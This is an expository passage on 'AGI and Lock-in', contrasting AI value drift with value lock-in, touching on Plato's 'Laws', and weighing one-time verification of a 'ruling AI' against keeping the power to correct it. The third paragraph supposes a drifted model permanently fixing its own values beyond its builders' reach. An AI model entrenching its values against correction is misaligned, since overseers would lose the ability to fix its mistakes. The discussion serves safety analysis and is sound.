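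*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, raises the opposite worry to value drift. It argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people do, would make it possible to preserve detailed values almost perfectly and build institutions that pursue them for millions of years or longer. Human institutions change partly because their leaders die and successors interpret the founders' wishes differently. An institution run by AI could store its founding values as digital data, keep many copies and correct any errors. If its members disagreed about what the founders meant, they could reactivate an early version of the system and ask it.

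The Athenian in the *Laws* wanted to make Magnesia's laws irreversible, and this kind of technology might do that. It would also preserve the founders' mistakes, including any they would have recognised later. But lock-in would be hard to achieve, because someone would have to solve alignment well enough to make AI systems pursue the chosen values, and the institution would have to be strong enough to defeat anyone who tried to change it. Drift is a worry because alignment is hard, so the dangers of drift and lock-in are unlikely to be greatest at the same time.

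AI systems' values could drift first and become permanent later. If a line of models drifts for ten generations and the tenth becomes able to fix its values permanently, those values will last, even though nobody chose them and the people who built the first model might have hated them.

Lock-in also affects how long people would have to keep verifying a ruling AI. If the AI could not drift, they would have to check it only once, but they could never correct a mistake in that check. Keeping the power to correct the AI would make an early mistake matter less, but people would have to go on checking for as long as it ruled. Keeping that power is safer while tests of a model's aims are as weak as they are now, but it works only as long as people understand the system well enough to know when to take power back.
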